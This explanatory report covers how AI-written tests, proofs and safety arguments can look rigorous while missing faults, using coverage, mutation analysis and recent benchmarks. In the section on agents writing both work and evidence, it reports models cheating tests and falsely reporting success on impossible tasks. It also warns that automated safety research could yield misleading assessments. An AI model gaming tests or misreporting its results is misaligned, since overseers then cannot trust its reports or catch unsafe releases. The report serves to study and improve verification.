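# Adversarial Evaluation of AI-Written Tests, Evidence and Arguments That Only Look Rigorous

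## What it means for a check to look rigorous and miss its target

Adversarial evaluation of a test, proof, paper or safety argument is an attempt to show that it does not establish what it is supposed to. The subject has grown because AI systems now write a good deal of software, mathematics and research, and often also write the evidence that this work is sound.

The test button on a household smoke alarm is a simple example of a check that can miss its target. According to Kidde, an alarm maker, pressing the button sounds the horn if the circuitry, horn and battery work. In some designs, the button also imitates the electrical signal that smoke would cause. No smoke reaches the sensor in either case, so an alarm with a worn-out sensor can still beep loudly, according to First Alert Store's *How to Test a Smoke Alarm*. Under the University of Rochester's testing procedure, technicians instead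 spray artificial smoke into the detector's sensing chamber and see whether it goes into alarm.

The owner of a smoke alarm wants to know whether smoke will set off the horn. This is the target property, the thing the check is meant to examine, but pressing the test button examines something narrower. The resulting beep is an example of superficial rigour, a sign of care that would be present whether or not the target property holds. In technical work, such signs include high coverage figures, formal notation, exact statistics and long lists of citations. An adversarial evaluator is a person, program or model that tests the target property itself, as a technician does by spraying aerosol test smoke at the alarm.

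### Tests, oracles and coverage

The parts of a check are easiest to see in software, because anyone can run the program. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into an input, the program, the output and an oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. Its running example is a function that returns true if a given year is a leap year. When a tester enters 1900, the function returns false. The tester can't tell from the run alone whether that is correct, and needs the rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The oracle is usually an expected value written into the test, together with an assertion, a line of code that makes the test fail if the output differs from that value.

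*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines the oracle for a test on a given version of a program as the test's expected result on that version. The definition does not specify whose expectation counts, and the paper acknowledges that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

Two oracles can also look the same and deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose two test files both assert that 1900 gives false, but one takes the value from the written calendar rule and the other copies it from the existing function's output. The copied value will expose a later change in behaviour, but it cannot expose a bug the function already had when the value was copied. Mughal and Bilal distinguish seven possible bases for an oracle, including a specification, the current code, a separate implementation and (new with language models) what the model learned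 in training. Just over half of the studies they reviewed describe oracles that work without a specification. This is understandable, since often none exists, but it leaves little to refer to when somebody disputes the verdict.

Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a test suite runs. Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, give the standard formulas:

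Line coverage = executed lines / executable lines × 100%

Branch coverage = executed branches / total branches × 100%

A branch here is one of the two ways a yes-or-no decision in the code can go. Neither formula contains an oracle, so deleting every assertion from a suite but keeping its calls to the program would leave both figures unchanged. Al-Ahmad and colleagues had ten configurations of language models write tests for 100 Python classes under four different prompts. Among the suites that ran, coverage was at or near its ceiling for every combination of model and prompt, so there was little difference to measure. The share of deliberately planted faults that the suites caught did vary, from 90.2% to 96.2% across the ten configurations.

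*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) works through a small example, a function that returns true if two intervals touch without overlapping. The function first checks whether the end of one interval equals the start of the other, then makes the same comparison in the opposite order. If either comparison is true, it checks that the intervals do not overlap. The original test uses one touching pair and one overlapping pair. The example then adds a deliberate bug that makes the first comparison always true.

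| Intervals | Correct answer | Answer from the broken function |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 and 10–20 (touching) | true | true |
| 0–10 and 5–20 (overlapping) | false | false |
| 0–10 and 15–20 (apart) | false | true |

The original test contains only the pairs in the top two rows, and it passes on the broken function. Adding the pair in the bottom row exposes the fault. Branch coverage stays at 66.7% because the new pair reaches no new branches, but the share of branch outcomes for which a forced change makes some test fail rises from 33.3% to 66.7%.

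Rahman and colleagues built a tool, Veritas, that repeats this experiment on every covered branch outcome in a project. Across eleven open-source Java projects, it could change 18% of the covered outcomes without any test failing. That figure is somewhat high as a measure of what the tests miss, because in about a third of the 22 cases the researchers examined closely, the change made no difference to the program's results. Half of the 22 needed a new input, as the interval function did, rather than stronger assertions on the old inputs.

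### The same parts outside software

Proofs, papers and safety arguments each contain something that serves as an oracle, although it isn't an explicit expected value. A safety argument, in the form engineers call an assurance case, consists of a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects the two.

| Item | Target property | What plays the oracle's part | Signs of care that an error can leave intact |
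|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The program behaves as intended | Expected values in the tests | High coverage, many tests |
| Machine-checked proof | The program or theorem has the property people meant | The formal statement that the software checks the proof against | A clean pass from the proof checker |
| Written proof | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | A reader's judgement of each step | Correct notation, familiar lemmas |
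| Research paper | The evidence supports the claim | A reviewer's judgement of what the data would look like if the claim were false | Exact statistics, citations |
| Safety argument | The system is safe enough to use | An assessor's judgement that the evidence bears the claim | Orderly structure, a large body of evidence |

A machine can answer at least part of the question in the upper rows, but the lower rows need a person or a model to judge, and that judgement can go wrong for the same reasons as the item itself.

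### Three ways to miss the target

Some checks cannot fail. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rebuild programs from scratch, includes several examples of weak model-written tests. One reads a program's output and asserts that it is not empty, but an error handler around both steps discards any failure, including a failed assertion, so the test passes even if the program prints nonsense. This is a vacuous pass, a check that succeeds without examining what it was meant to examine. A statement that only prints a value has the same weakness if nobody reads the output, and *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that test files written by coding agents contain more of these statements than assertions.

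Other checks can fail, but they test something other than their target. Another *ProgramBench* example requests a program's help text and then checks only that the program exited without an error, so it would catch a crash but miss a blank help page. The button on the smoke alarm is also this kind of check, as is coverage when a manager uses it to grade how well the tests detect faults.

A flawed check is hardest to spot when it shares the mistake it should catch. For example, a coding agent that takes every fourth year to be a leap year might write a function that way, then write a test that expects true for 1900, which was not a leap year. The assertion is exact and examines the right behaviour, but it passes because its expected value contains the same error as the code. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, treat this as a modern form of an old problem. An experiment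 by Knight and Leveson had already shown that even independently developed versions of a program fail in correlated ways. Having a second author write the tests therefore helps less than one might hope, particularly if that author reads the code first.

Deliberately breaking the program exposes a check that cannot fail. It also exposes a check that tests the wrong thing, provided the break affects the target property. It does not expose a mistake that the program and the test share. If someone changes the faulty leap-year function to return false for 1900, the correct answer, the test fails because it expects the original wrong answer. The test therefore appears to be sensitive to bugs. Finding the shared mistake requires a source of truth that is not based on the same misreading.

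### Changing the truth and keeping the appearance

All the evaluators in this field keep the work's appearance fixed, change whether it is correct, and see whether the verdict changes. Veritas reverses a single decision in a program and leaves the test suite as it was. For a proof or a paper, the equivalent is to insert an error without changing the notation, length or tone. If the sound and flawed versions get the same verdict, the verdict was based on something other than soundness.

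Both halves of the principle are hard to satisfy. An insertion may fail to change the truth, as with the branch reversals that made no difference to any result. It may also change the appearance, for example by leaving an awkward join in the prose, which lets an evaluator score well by spotting the join.

Scoring needs three definitions. A false acceptance is a flawed item that the evaluator passes. A false alarm is a sound item that it rejects. Discrimination combines the two:

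Discrimination = P(accept | sound) − P(accept | flawed)

The score is the share of sound items accepted minus the share of flawed items accepted, which equals 1 minus the false-alarm rate minus the false-acceptance rate. A perfect evaluator scores 1. An evaluator that accepts everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, one that rejects everything scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0 on average.

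A check can have high accuracy without distinguishing sound papers from flawed ones. Suppose 90 of 100 papers are sound and 10 are flawed. Accepting all of them is right 90% of the time, but its discrimination, the acceptance rate for sound papers minus the rate for flawed ones, is zero. A careful reviewer who accepts 81 of the sound papers and 2 of the flawed ones is right only 89% of the time, but has a discrimination of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

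Discrimination counts a false alarm and a false acceptance as equally bad, which they rarely are when the question is whether to release something dangerous. It also doesn't reflect how common flaws are, which the person relying on the verdict needs to know. With the 90 sound and 10 flawed papers, about 2% of what the careful reviewer accepts is flawed. If half of the 100 papers were flawed, the same reviewer would accept 45 sound ones and 10 flawed ones, so 18% of the accepted papers would be flawed. Any score also holds only for the kinds of flaw that somebody tested.

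The same arithmetic applies to a test suite, which accepts or rejects programs, and to an adversarial evaluator, which accepts or rejects the test suite. Either can accept something it should reject.

An adversarial evaluator has five parts, and Veritas happens to show them all clearly:

- The item examined, which for Veritas is a project's existing test suite.
- A statement of what the item should establish. Here it is that some test would fail if a given covered decision went the other way.
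- A source of flaws. Veritas generates them mechanically, one forced decision at a time; in other systems a person or a language model writes them.
- A judge that turns what happened into a verdict. Veritas credits a detection only if the test passed on the unaltered program, failed on the altered one, and the failure can be traced to that decision. It does not count a timeout.
- The ground truth, meaning whatever settles whether an item really was flawed. Veritas knows that it altered a decision. Whether the alteration made the program wrong is a separate matter, and in the 22 cases the researchers settled it by inspection.

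### When one agent writes both the work and the evidence

In the usual workflow that Sion and April describe, a coding agent reads a specification, writes the program, writes and runs the tests, fixes what fails and reports that the change is ready. The same system therefore chooses the expected values, interprets the failures and signals that the code can be released. Standards for critical software have long required verifiers to be independent of developers, and Sion and April give three reasons to think that agents need the same separation. First, when passing the tests ends the job, the tests become the goal, and an agent can pass them without meeting the intent of the specification. Second, the code and the tests may be based on the same misreading of the specification. Third, even an agent that has read the specification correctly tests only the cases it thinks of. In their experiment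 on separating builder from verifier, only the third problem appeared. The programs were correct, but the agent's tests were incomplete.

Human review used to make up for some of this. Agents now produce code faster than people can read it line by line, so reviewers rely on evidence about the code instead, and evidence that only looks rigorous does more harm than it used to.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents research whether the next generation of agents is safe to deploy. It argues that this could produce compelling but badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers have no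 practice in spotting.

Another main concern is that errors may be correlated. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, all ten would mislead about once in ten million cases. If all ten depend on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they would all mislead in 20% of cases. The papers would look the same in both situations, and the second is more likely when they come from agents that share weights and training data.

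This argument is about where automation may lead, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. But they also cite developers' own reports from earlier in 2026 in which, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People usually discover a false report about software when they use the program, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone had found the error.

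## Planting faults in code to see whether a test notices

The most direct way to find out whether a test would notice a fault is to plant one in the code, which is called mutation analysis or mutation testing. A mutant is a copy of the program with one deliberate fault, and the analysis counts how many mutants make the test suite fail. Veritas is a narrow version that forces one branch decision at a time. General mutation tools also change numbers, comparisons, arithmetic signs and return values.

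### The procedure, worked on a delivery fee

1. Run the test suite on the original program and confirm that every test passes.
2. Copy the program and make one small change to the copy.
3. Run the suite on the copy. If at least one test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has "survived".
4. Repeat with a fresh copy for each change.
5. Set aside the equivalent mutants, meaning those that behave exactly like the original on every valid input, and compute the score.

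Mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Suppose a shop charges a delivery fee of 5 if an order's total is below 50, and 0 otherwise. A tester makes four mutants. The table gives the fee each version charges on three orders.

| Version of the program | Total 20 | Total 50 | Total 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fee of 5 becomes 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| "<" becomes "≤" | 5 | 5 | 0 |
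| Threshold of 50 becomes 60 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fee of 0 becomes 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

All three suites run every line and take both branches, so each has 100% coverage, but their mutation scores differ. Suite A runs the totals 20 and 80 and asserts only that the result is a number. Every mutant also returns a number, so Suite A scores 0/4. Suite B runs the same totals and asserts the exact fees. It scores 2/4 because it kills the two mutants that change a fee but misses the two that move the boundary, which isn't near 20 or 80. Suite C adds a total of 50 with an expected fee of 0, and scores 4/4.

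A perfect score covers only the mutants that somebody made. A fifth mutant, with the threshold at 40, would give the right fee on all three of suite C's orders and survive, so the score would drop to 4/5. A test with a total of 49 and an expected fee of 5 would kill it. For whole-number totals, the tests at 49 and 50 together catch any change that only moves the threshold.

Changing "< 50" to "≤ 49" produces an equivalent mutant if totals are always whole numbers, because both versions then charge the same for every order. If an order can come to 49.50, the same edit is a real fault, because the original charges 5 for that order and the mutant charges nothing. Equivalence depends on which inputs are valid, which the code alone may not show. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so people either inspect the surviving mutants or accept some error in the score.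 One earlier estimate is that 5–20% of generated mutants are equivalent. At that rate, a perfect suite would score only 80–95% if nobody removed them.

Tests written by language models can come close to Suite A, even though it looks contrived. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which model-written tests for one short Java problem reached 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of 4%. Over 104 problems from the same collection, tests that Llama-3.3 wrote without any information about mutants averaged 96.2% line coverage and a mutation score of 77.9%.

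A second set of 100 harder problems is perhaps more telling, because coverage ranked the tools the wrong way round. EvoSuite, an older test generator that searches for inputs to maximise coverage, reached 99.0% of lines but killed 58.9% of mutants. Llama-3.3 reached 96.3% of lines and killed 69.9%. (All these averages are somewhat low, since the researchers dropped problems on which both EvoSuite and their own method had killed every mutant.)

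One of their examples has the same kind of boundary fault as the delivery-fee example. A function that validates dates rejects any day below 1, and a mutant changes "below 1" to "1 or below", so the two versions differ only on day 1. Llama-3.3 tended to test day 0, which both versions reject, and days from 2 upwards, which both accept.

### Faults written to get past the existing tests

Rule-based tools apply a fixed list of small edits wherever they fit, and most of the resulting mutants are of little use. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, ran one such tool, mutmut, on 164 short Python problems and got 2,841 mutants. Of these, 1,063 failed to run or timed out, and the existing tests caught another 1,473.

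Their alternative is to show the tests to the language model that writes the fault. The model receives the task description, a correct solution and the existing tests, and must write a test-aware mutant, which is a realistic bug that passes all the tests but gives a wrong answer on some other valid input. Suite C checks the fee, so a model given that suite would be more likely to try a threshold of 40 than to change the fee.

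A mutant that passes the tests might still be equivalent to the original code, so the experiment needed a way to identify real faults. Kiele and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of Python exercises for which a later project, EvalPlus, had written much larger test suites. The model saw only the original tests, which averaged 7.7 per problem for HumanEval and 3 for MBPP. EvalPlus's suites, roughly 80 and 35 times as large, were hidden from it. A mutant counted as a verified fault if it passed all the original tests and failed at least one hidden test. Each model had one attempt per problem, with no feedback.

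| Who wrote the faults | Verified faults, HumanEval | Verified faults, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not shown the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of five models. The weakest, GPT-4.1 Mini, rose from 5.5% to 31.7% on HumanEval when it could see the tests.

Because mutmut makes many mutants per problem, its total of verified faults on HumanEval is closer to Gemini's (126 against 144) than their percentages are. However, a developer who inspected every mutant that survived the original tests would have to read 305 of mutmut's to find those 126 faults, and only 153 of Gemini's to find 144.

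Seeing the tests did not make the bugs subtler. In both conditions, the typical verified fault made about 10–30% of the hidden tests fail. When Gemini could not see the tests, it still wrote working bugs, but the existing tests caught 143 of the 164. Trial and error can supply much of the missing information. When Kiele and colleagues allowed two more attempts and told the model what had gone wrong, its success rate without seeing the tests rose to 83.5%, compared with 98.2% when it saw them.

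Another 65 of Gemini's test-aware mutants also passed the hidden tests. One of the researchers checked them by hand and judged 9 to be equivalent, 7 to exploit an ambiguity in the task, and 49 to be real bugs that the enlarged suites missed. One problem, for example, is to count how often a substring occurs in a string, and no hidden test uses an empty substring. The verified-fault rates are therefore probably a little low, although this estimate depends on one person's labels.

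The original tests were few and the functions short, so getting past them was fairly easy, and the study doesn't establish how the method would fare against a thorough suite. Test-aware mutants also can't give a fair mutation score. The writer picks each fault because the suite misses it, so even a good suite would do badly on them. Their use is to point to the next test worth writing. (Some training methods set a fault writer and a test writer against each other on this basis.)

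### TestSuiteBench: whole applications, one requirement at a time

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026) extends fault planting from short functions to complete programs. The benchmark contains 165 open-source command-line applications in Rust, Go, C and C++. The median application has about 7,000 lines of code and the largest has 1.6 million. An agent receives a written specification and must produce a full test suite without seeing the program, much as it would for software that doesn't exist yet.

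The applications come from *ProgramBench*, each with a reference implementation (a program taken as correct) and a reference test suite (median 679 tests). A coding agent wrote each specification by describing everything the reference tests check. The researchers then had agents build programs and tests from the draft, traced the failures, and rewrote any passage at fault. They stopped when the specification accounted for fewer than 5% of the failures in generated tests.

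Each application has 74 mutants on average, and the aim is for each mutant to break one requirement and leave everything else working:

1. Link each section of the specification to the reference tests that check it, and choose up to six target tests per section, preferring tests that few other sections share.
2. For each target test, have a coding agent alter the program so that it violates the behaviour that the test checks.
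3. Run the reference suite on the results, keep the best three mutants per section, and have an agent narrow those that also break unrelated tests.
4. Drop any mutant that its target test fails to catch, or that more than 20% of the other tests catch.

For 73% of the finished mutants, exactly one reference test fails. Before the narrowing step the figure was 32%.

A planted fault can be so narrow that only the test it was written against is likely to catch it. In a trial with looser instructions, the agent altered a tool called hostctl so that it went wrong only when the user added three domains with exactly the names in the target test. No other tester could be expected to guess those names. When told to change the underlying logic instead, the agent wrote a mutant that keeps only the first of three domains, whatever their names. A manual check also found mutants that were too easy to catch,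 in 20 applications. Their specifications included the line number where the program crashes, and because that number differed in every mutant, one test of the crash message could kill all of them. The researchers blanked out the line numbers.

To score a suite, Egashira and colleagues first run it three times on the reference implementation and discard any test that fails or gives inconsistent results, because a test that always fails would otherwise kill every mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the remaining tests kill. At least one reference test kills each mutant in the set, so there are no equivalent mutants to subtract. Each agent also built a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran the reference tests on it.

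| Model | Mutation score of its tests | Its tests that pass on the reference implementation | Reference tests that its own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

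On average, 88% of the generated tests were valid and the agents' programs passed 82% of the reference tests, but every agent's tests killed fewer than 60% of the mutants. A developer who ran one of the better suites would see many correct tests and have little reason to suspect that the suite missed many of the planted faults.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify, but the percentages for building and verifying are not on the same scale. A program can meet a requirement that nobody has written a test for, and many reference tests check behaviour that any reasonable program gets right. A suite gets credit for catching a mutant only if it tries the right input and checks the right part of the output, and usually only one reference test in several hundred does both. The mutants are designed to be hard to catch, so scores on them shouldn't be compared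 with the much higher scores that Al-Ahmad and colleagues reported for single Python classes.

An agent might leave out tests it is unsure about because the specification is vague. Better evidence comes from an experiment that rules out this explanation by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the working reference program to try things on, as well as the specification. The share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score barely moved, from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could have used the program to answer nearly any question about correct behavior, but it still didn't test enough behaviors.

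Part of the trouble is that it wrote too few tests, about 80% fewer than the reference suites contain, while Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer. More reasoning effort helps up to a point. Sol's score rose from 31.3% at its lowest tested reasoning setting to 46.5% at its highest, while the cost per application rose from $0.45 to $2.40. Pooling the models' suites helps only a little. Opus 5 alone killed 54% of all the mutants in the benchmark, and adding Sol's and Gemini's suites brought the total to 59%. The three models share most of their gaps, which are often untested combinations of inputs.

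Some agents used mutation analysis without being told to. Opus 5 planted faults to check its own tests in 33 of the 165 applications, and it also had the highest score. But Sol never planted faults and still scored higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which did so four times.

The benchmark makes the task easier for agents by giving them specifications far more detailed than most documentation. On 30 applications with extensive official documentation, Sol's mutation score was 25.5% with the benchmark's specification and 4.0% with the developers' own documents. The faults are artificial. Each breaks a single requirement, chosen to cover the specification evenly, and the bugs that programmers or agents introduce may not be spread that way. The reference implementations may also have bugs, in which case the specification and the tests treat those bugs as correct behaviour.

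### Whether killing mutants predicts catching bugs

All of this assumes that a test suite that detects planted faults will also detect real ones. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, start from the observation that a good test suite detects real faults. That is little use as a definition because nobody usually knows what all the real faults are. Planted faults, or mutants, are attractive because the people running the test know what they are.

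Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, asked whether coverage could serve as a measure of how effective a test suite is. Suites with higher coverage were more effective, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation fell to low or moderate. In a short review of the paper under the same title, It Will Never Work in Theory (2021) attributes most of the predictive value to the number of tests. But Inozemtseva and Holmes measured effectiveness by killed mutants, so their result applies to real bugs only to the extent that mutants are a good stand-in for them. Papadakis and colleagues later compared mutation score with the detection of real bugs, and again much of the relationship disappeared once they controlled for suite size.

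Those studies mainly used tests written by people. The current evidence for model-written tests comes from Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, which examines whether those scores correlate with the tests' effectiveness. They used 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs with the code from before and after the developers' fix. Eleven models wrote over 100,000 tests in 13 settings, since two of the models were run both with and without extended reasoning. A bug counted as caught if at least one test passed on the fixed code and failed on the buggy code.

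In the first half of the study, the models wrote their tests from the fixed code. This resembles regression testing, where the program is currently correct and the tests should catch later changes that break it. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for each of the 13 model settings. Across these averages, branch coverage and mutation score each had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of real bugs caught. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and the researchers call anything below 0.4 weak. Holding the number of tests fixed made only a modest difference, unlike in the older studies.

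Among suites from a single model, however, the correlations were weak for both measures and every model. A higher average score is therefore a reasonable sign that one model writes better tests than another, but scores are a poor way to tell which of a model's own suites is better. A likely explanation is that more capable models both reach more code and write better expected values. If so, getting a model to raise its coverage may not make its tests catch more bugs.

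Mutation score did no better than branch coverage, which takes much less work to measure. A variant that counts only mutants in code the tests run, which removes most of the effect of coverage, had a weaker correlation of 0.49 that was not statistically significant. This suggests but, with only 13 data points, can't establish that much of the mutation score's predictive value here came from the tests reaching the faulty code.

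The second half of the study repeated the coverage analysis with tests that the models wrote from the buggy code. Coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection, even between models. Models often mistook the faulty behaviour for the intended behaviour. For example, one method should treat two texts as equal if their contents match, but the buggy version also requires them to be stored in the same way. A model that read the buggy version wrote a test asserting that two matching texts are not equal.

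Mutation analysis doesn't apply when the program and its tests share a mistake, because it first requires every test to pass on the unaltered program. Suppose the shop had wanted to charge for delivery on orders of exactly 50. The program and suite C would then share a mistake, as in the leap-year example, but suite C would still score 4/4. The one test that would reveal the bug expects a fee of 5 at 50. It fails on the unaltered program, so the tester would have to remove it before starting the analysis.

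In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters when models write both the program and the tests. They collected 73,785 faulty programs from five models and set aside 43,272 whose faults almost any test could reveal. From the rest, they kept only the fault that was hardest to detect for each task, 6,066 in all. They then sampled small test suites that matched the statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score of a much larger pool of tests.

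The study measures separately whether a test's input makes the faulty program give a wrong output (triggering) and whether the test's expected value exposes that output as wrong (detection). Suites chosen for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those chosen for branch coverage 38.9%, and those chosen for mutation score 32.2%, but they detected only about 1–2%. The triggering rates are low partly because the study used the hardest faults, and Hamidi and colleagues also suspect that models make different mistakes from the human ones that mutation tools imitate. The drop from about a third to 1–2% comes from the expected values, since in those cases the test produced the wrong output and accepted it. When the researchers hid the code and had the models work out expected values from the task description, detection improved by only about 6.6% on average.

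## What AI-written tests leave unchecked or get wrong

A mutation score doesn't show why tests miss some planted faults. The tests may never try an input that exposes the fault, or their assertions may be too loose to fail on a wrong answer.

### Five patterns in one small function

Suppose a shop lets customers type in a discount:

```
def discounted(price, percent_text):
    try:
        percent = int(percent_text)
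    except ValueError:
        return price
    return price * (100 - percent) / 100
```

The function converts the text to a whole number. If the text isn't a number, the `except` lines take over and the customer pays the full price. The shop also wants to ignore negative discounts, but the programmer forgot about them, so a "discount" of −25% raises a price of 80 to 100. A model could write any of these tests for it:

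| Pattern | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs only | `assert discounted(80, "25") == 60` and nothing else | No test tries a negative discount, so the bug stays hidden |
| Error handling never reached | Exact tests for `"10"`, `"25"` and `"50"` | The `except` lines never run, and could return 0 without any test failing |
| Assertion too coarse to fail | `assert discounted(80, "25") > 0` | Passes even if the function takes off 25 instead of 25% |
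| Wrong expected value | `assert discounted(80, "25") == 55` | Fails, although the function is right for this input |
| Expected value copied from faulty code | `assert discounted(80, "-25") == 100` | Passes now, and fails once someone fixes the bug |

A wrong expected value does little harm if the code is correct, because the test fails and somebody has to look at it. An expected value copied from the output of faulty code is worse, because the test passes. If the input is unusual and the assertion is exact, a reviewer would probably count it among the better tests.

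Some of the weak tests in *ProgramBench* make coarse assertions. One accepts output that starts with either of two compiler commands, regardless of which is correct. Another checks for a single asterisk anywhere in the output.

A test can also check a program's result and ignore what the program did along the way. Suppose a checkout program should send one receipt by email. A test would normally replace the email service with a mock, a stand-in that records how the program called it, and assert that there was exactly one call. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compares model-written tests of this kind with reference tests. Errors in assertions about calls made up 67–82% of the coding agents' errors, and most often the agent had left the assertion out. Without that assertion, the checkout test would pass whether the program sent one receipt, two or none.

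### How BlindSpotEval scores a test

In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator called BlindSpotEval to sort such gaps by type. It applies fixed rules to the code of a Java function to list its obligations, meaning the behaviours that a test ought to exercise or verify. It then gives the test three scores that follow the usual stages of a unit test: arranging inputs, acting by calling the function, and asserting something about the result.

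Boundary-Value Adequacy (BVA) measures whether tests try a required set of inputs. Most of these inputs depend on the types of the function's parameters: zero and a negative value for a number, both true and false for a boolean, an empty value for a text or list, and null (Java's marker for a missing object) for any object. Comparisons in the code add more. For example, `x < 5` requires values below, at and above 5.

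BVA of one parameter = obligations covered / obligations that apply

A test's overall score is the average of its scores for each parameter. A Java version of the discount function would have two obligations for the price (zero and negative) and two for the text (null and empty). A test that calls the function once with 80 and "25" and once with 0 and an empty text covers one of the two obligations for each parameter, so it scores 0.5. BlindSpotEval reads these values from the test's source code, and the score doesn't depend on whether the test checks anything.

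Branch coverage can miss an untested case. If a function starts by checking whether a string is null or empty, tests with one empty string and one ordinary string will cover both branches without testing null.

Control-Flow Adequacy (CFA) measures how well a test checks the paths through the function. For each decision or error handler, BlindSpotEval makes mutants that alter only that construct, then checks whether the test fails. It makes an `if` condition always true, then always false, and gives half a point for each change the test detects. It also empties catch blocks (Java's equivalent of Python's `except` blocks) and removes statements that throw an exception.

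CFA = points earned / constructs with a working mutant

Oracle Strength (OS) measures the strength of the assertions. BlindSpotEval changes what the function returns, for example by reversing true and false, adding 1 to a whole number or replacing an object's details with default values. It also replaces exceptions with ones of another type.

OS = changes that the test's checks detect / changes at places the test reaches

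In both of its scores that use mutants, BlindSpotEval gives a test credit only when a check fails, not when the test crashes. Suppose a test looks up a customer and reads the customer's name, but never asserts what the name should be. If a mutant returns null, reading the name crashes the test. An ordinary mutation score would count that crash as a kill, even though the test would still pass if a mutant returned the wrong customer. The one exception is for a mutant that throws a different type of error. If the test handles the original type and the new one escapes, that counts as a detection, because the test distinguished between them.

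CFA and OS also depend on each other, and a test that skips the difficult cases can still have a high OS. Suppose a function returns a value for good input and throws an exception for bad input, and a test checks the returned value exactly but never supplies bad input. The throw statement scores 0 on CFA because the test never reaches it. OS excludes the statement for the same reason, so the test's OS is 1/1.

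### What 14,320 generated tests missed

To apply these scores, Shi and colleagues assembled ObligBench, a collection of real Java functions with their obligations listed. Its main set has 895 complex functions with a median length of about 35 lines, and its comparison set has 700 simple ones with a median of 3 lines. Four models (GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini-3.6-flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B) each wrote four test files for every complex function, for a total of 14,320. They wrote one from the code alone, one from a plan they wrote first, one from a plan plus one round of feedback on surviving mutants, and one through Panta, a tool that generates and repairs tests in a loop.

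Of these files, 19.7% failed to compile or failed when run. Another 7.5% were placeholders from Panta that assert only that true is true. Excluding these and a few unclassified cases, 3,991 files in total, left 10,329 to score.

Wrong assertions account for 15.6% of the excluded files, or about 4% of all the files the models wrote. The study assumes the function is correct and counts an assertion as wrong if its expected value disagrees with the function, so a test that exposed a real bug would also be counted as wrong. Much of the overall failure rate comes from Qwen3-Coder-30B, which produced 59% of the excluded files. The other three models failed on 13–18% of the files they wrote.

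The next table gives the average score for each type of obligation. A score of 1 would mean that the tests covered or detected every case.

| Score | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary values | False 0.938, true 0.931 | Empty 0.388, null 0.348, negative 0.238 |
| Control flow | One-line conditionals 0.520, else-if 0.519 | Default case of a switch 0.312, catch block 0.100 |
| Oracle strength | True-or-false results 0.899, text 0.862 | Exceptions 0.625, details inside some objects 0.325 |

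The tests tried a null input in 34.8% of the cases where one applied, a negative input in 23.8% and an empty input in 38.8%. These three types make up three-quarters of all boundary obligations.

Shi and colleagues suggest that models struggle to reason about cases that the code doesn't spell out. That may be part of the explanation, but GPT-5.4's coverage of null inputs rose from 33% to 66% when it planned its tests before writing them, so the problem seems to be more habit than inability. When it also received feedback on surviving mutants, it reached 69% for null, 62% for negative and 55% for empty inputs, which still leaves many cases untested.

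The percentages probably somewhat understate how much the tests cover of what a good tester would have checked. BlindSpotEval creates obligations from a parameter's type alone, so a function gets one for null even if no caller would ever pass null. It also gives credit only for values it can identify, and it couldn't identify the values of 29.3% of the arguments in the tests.

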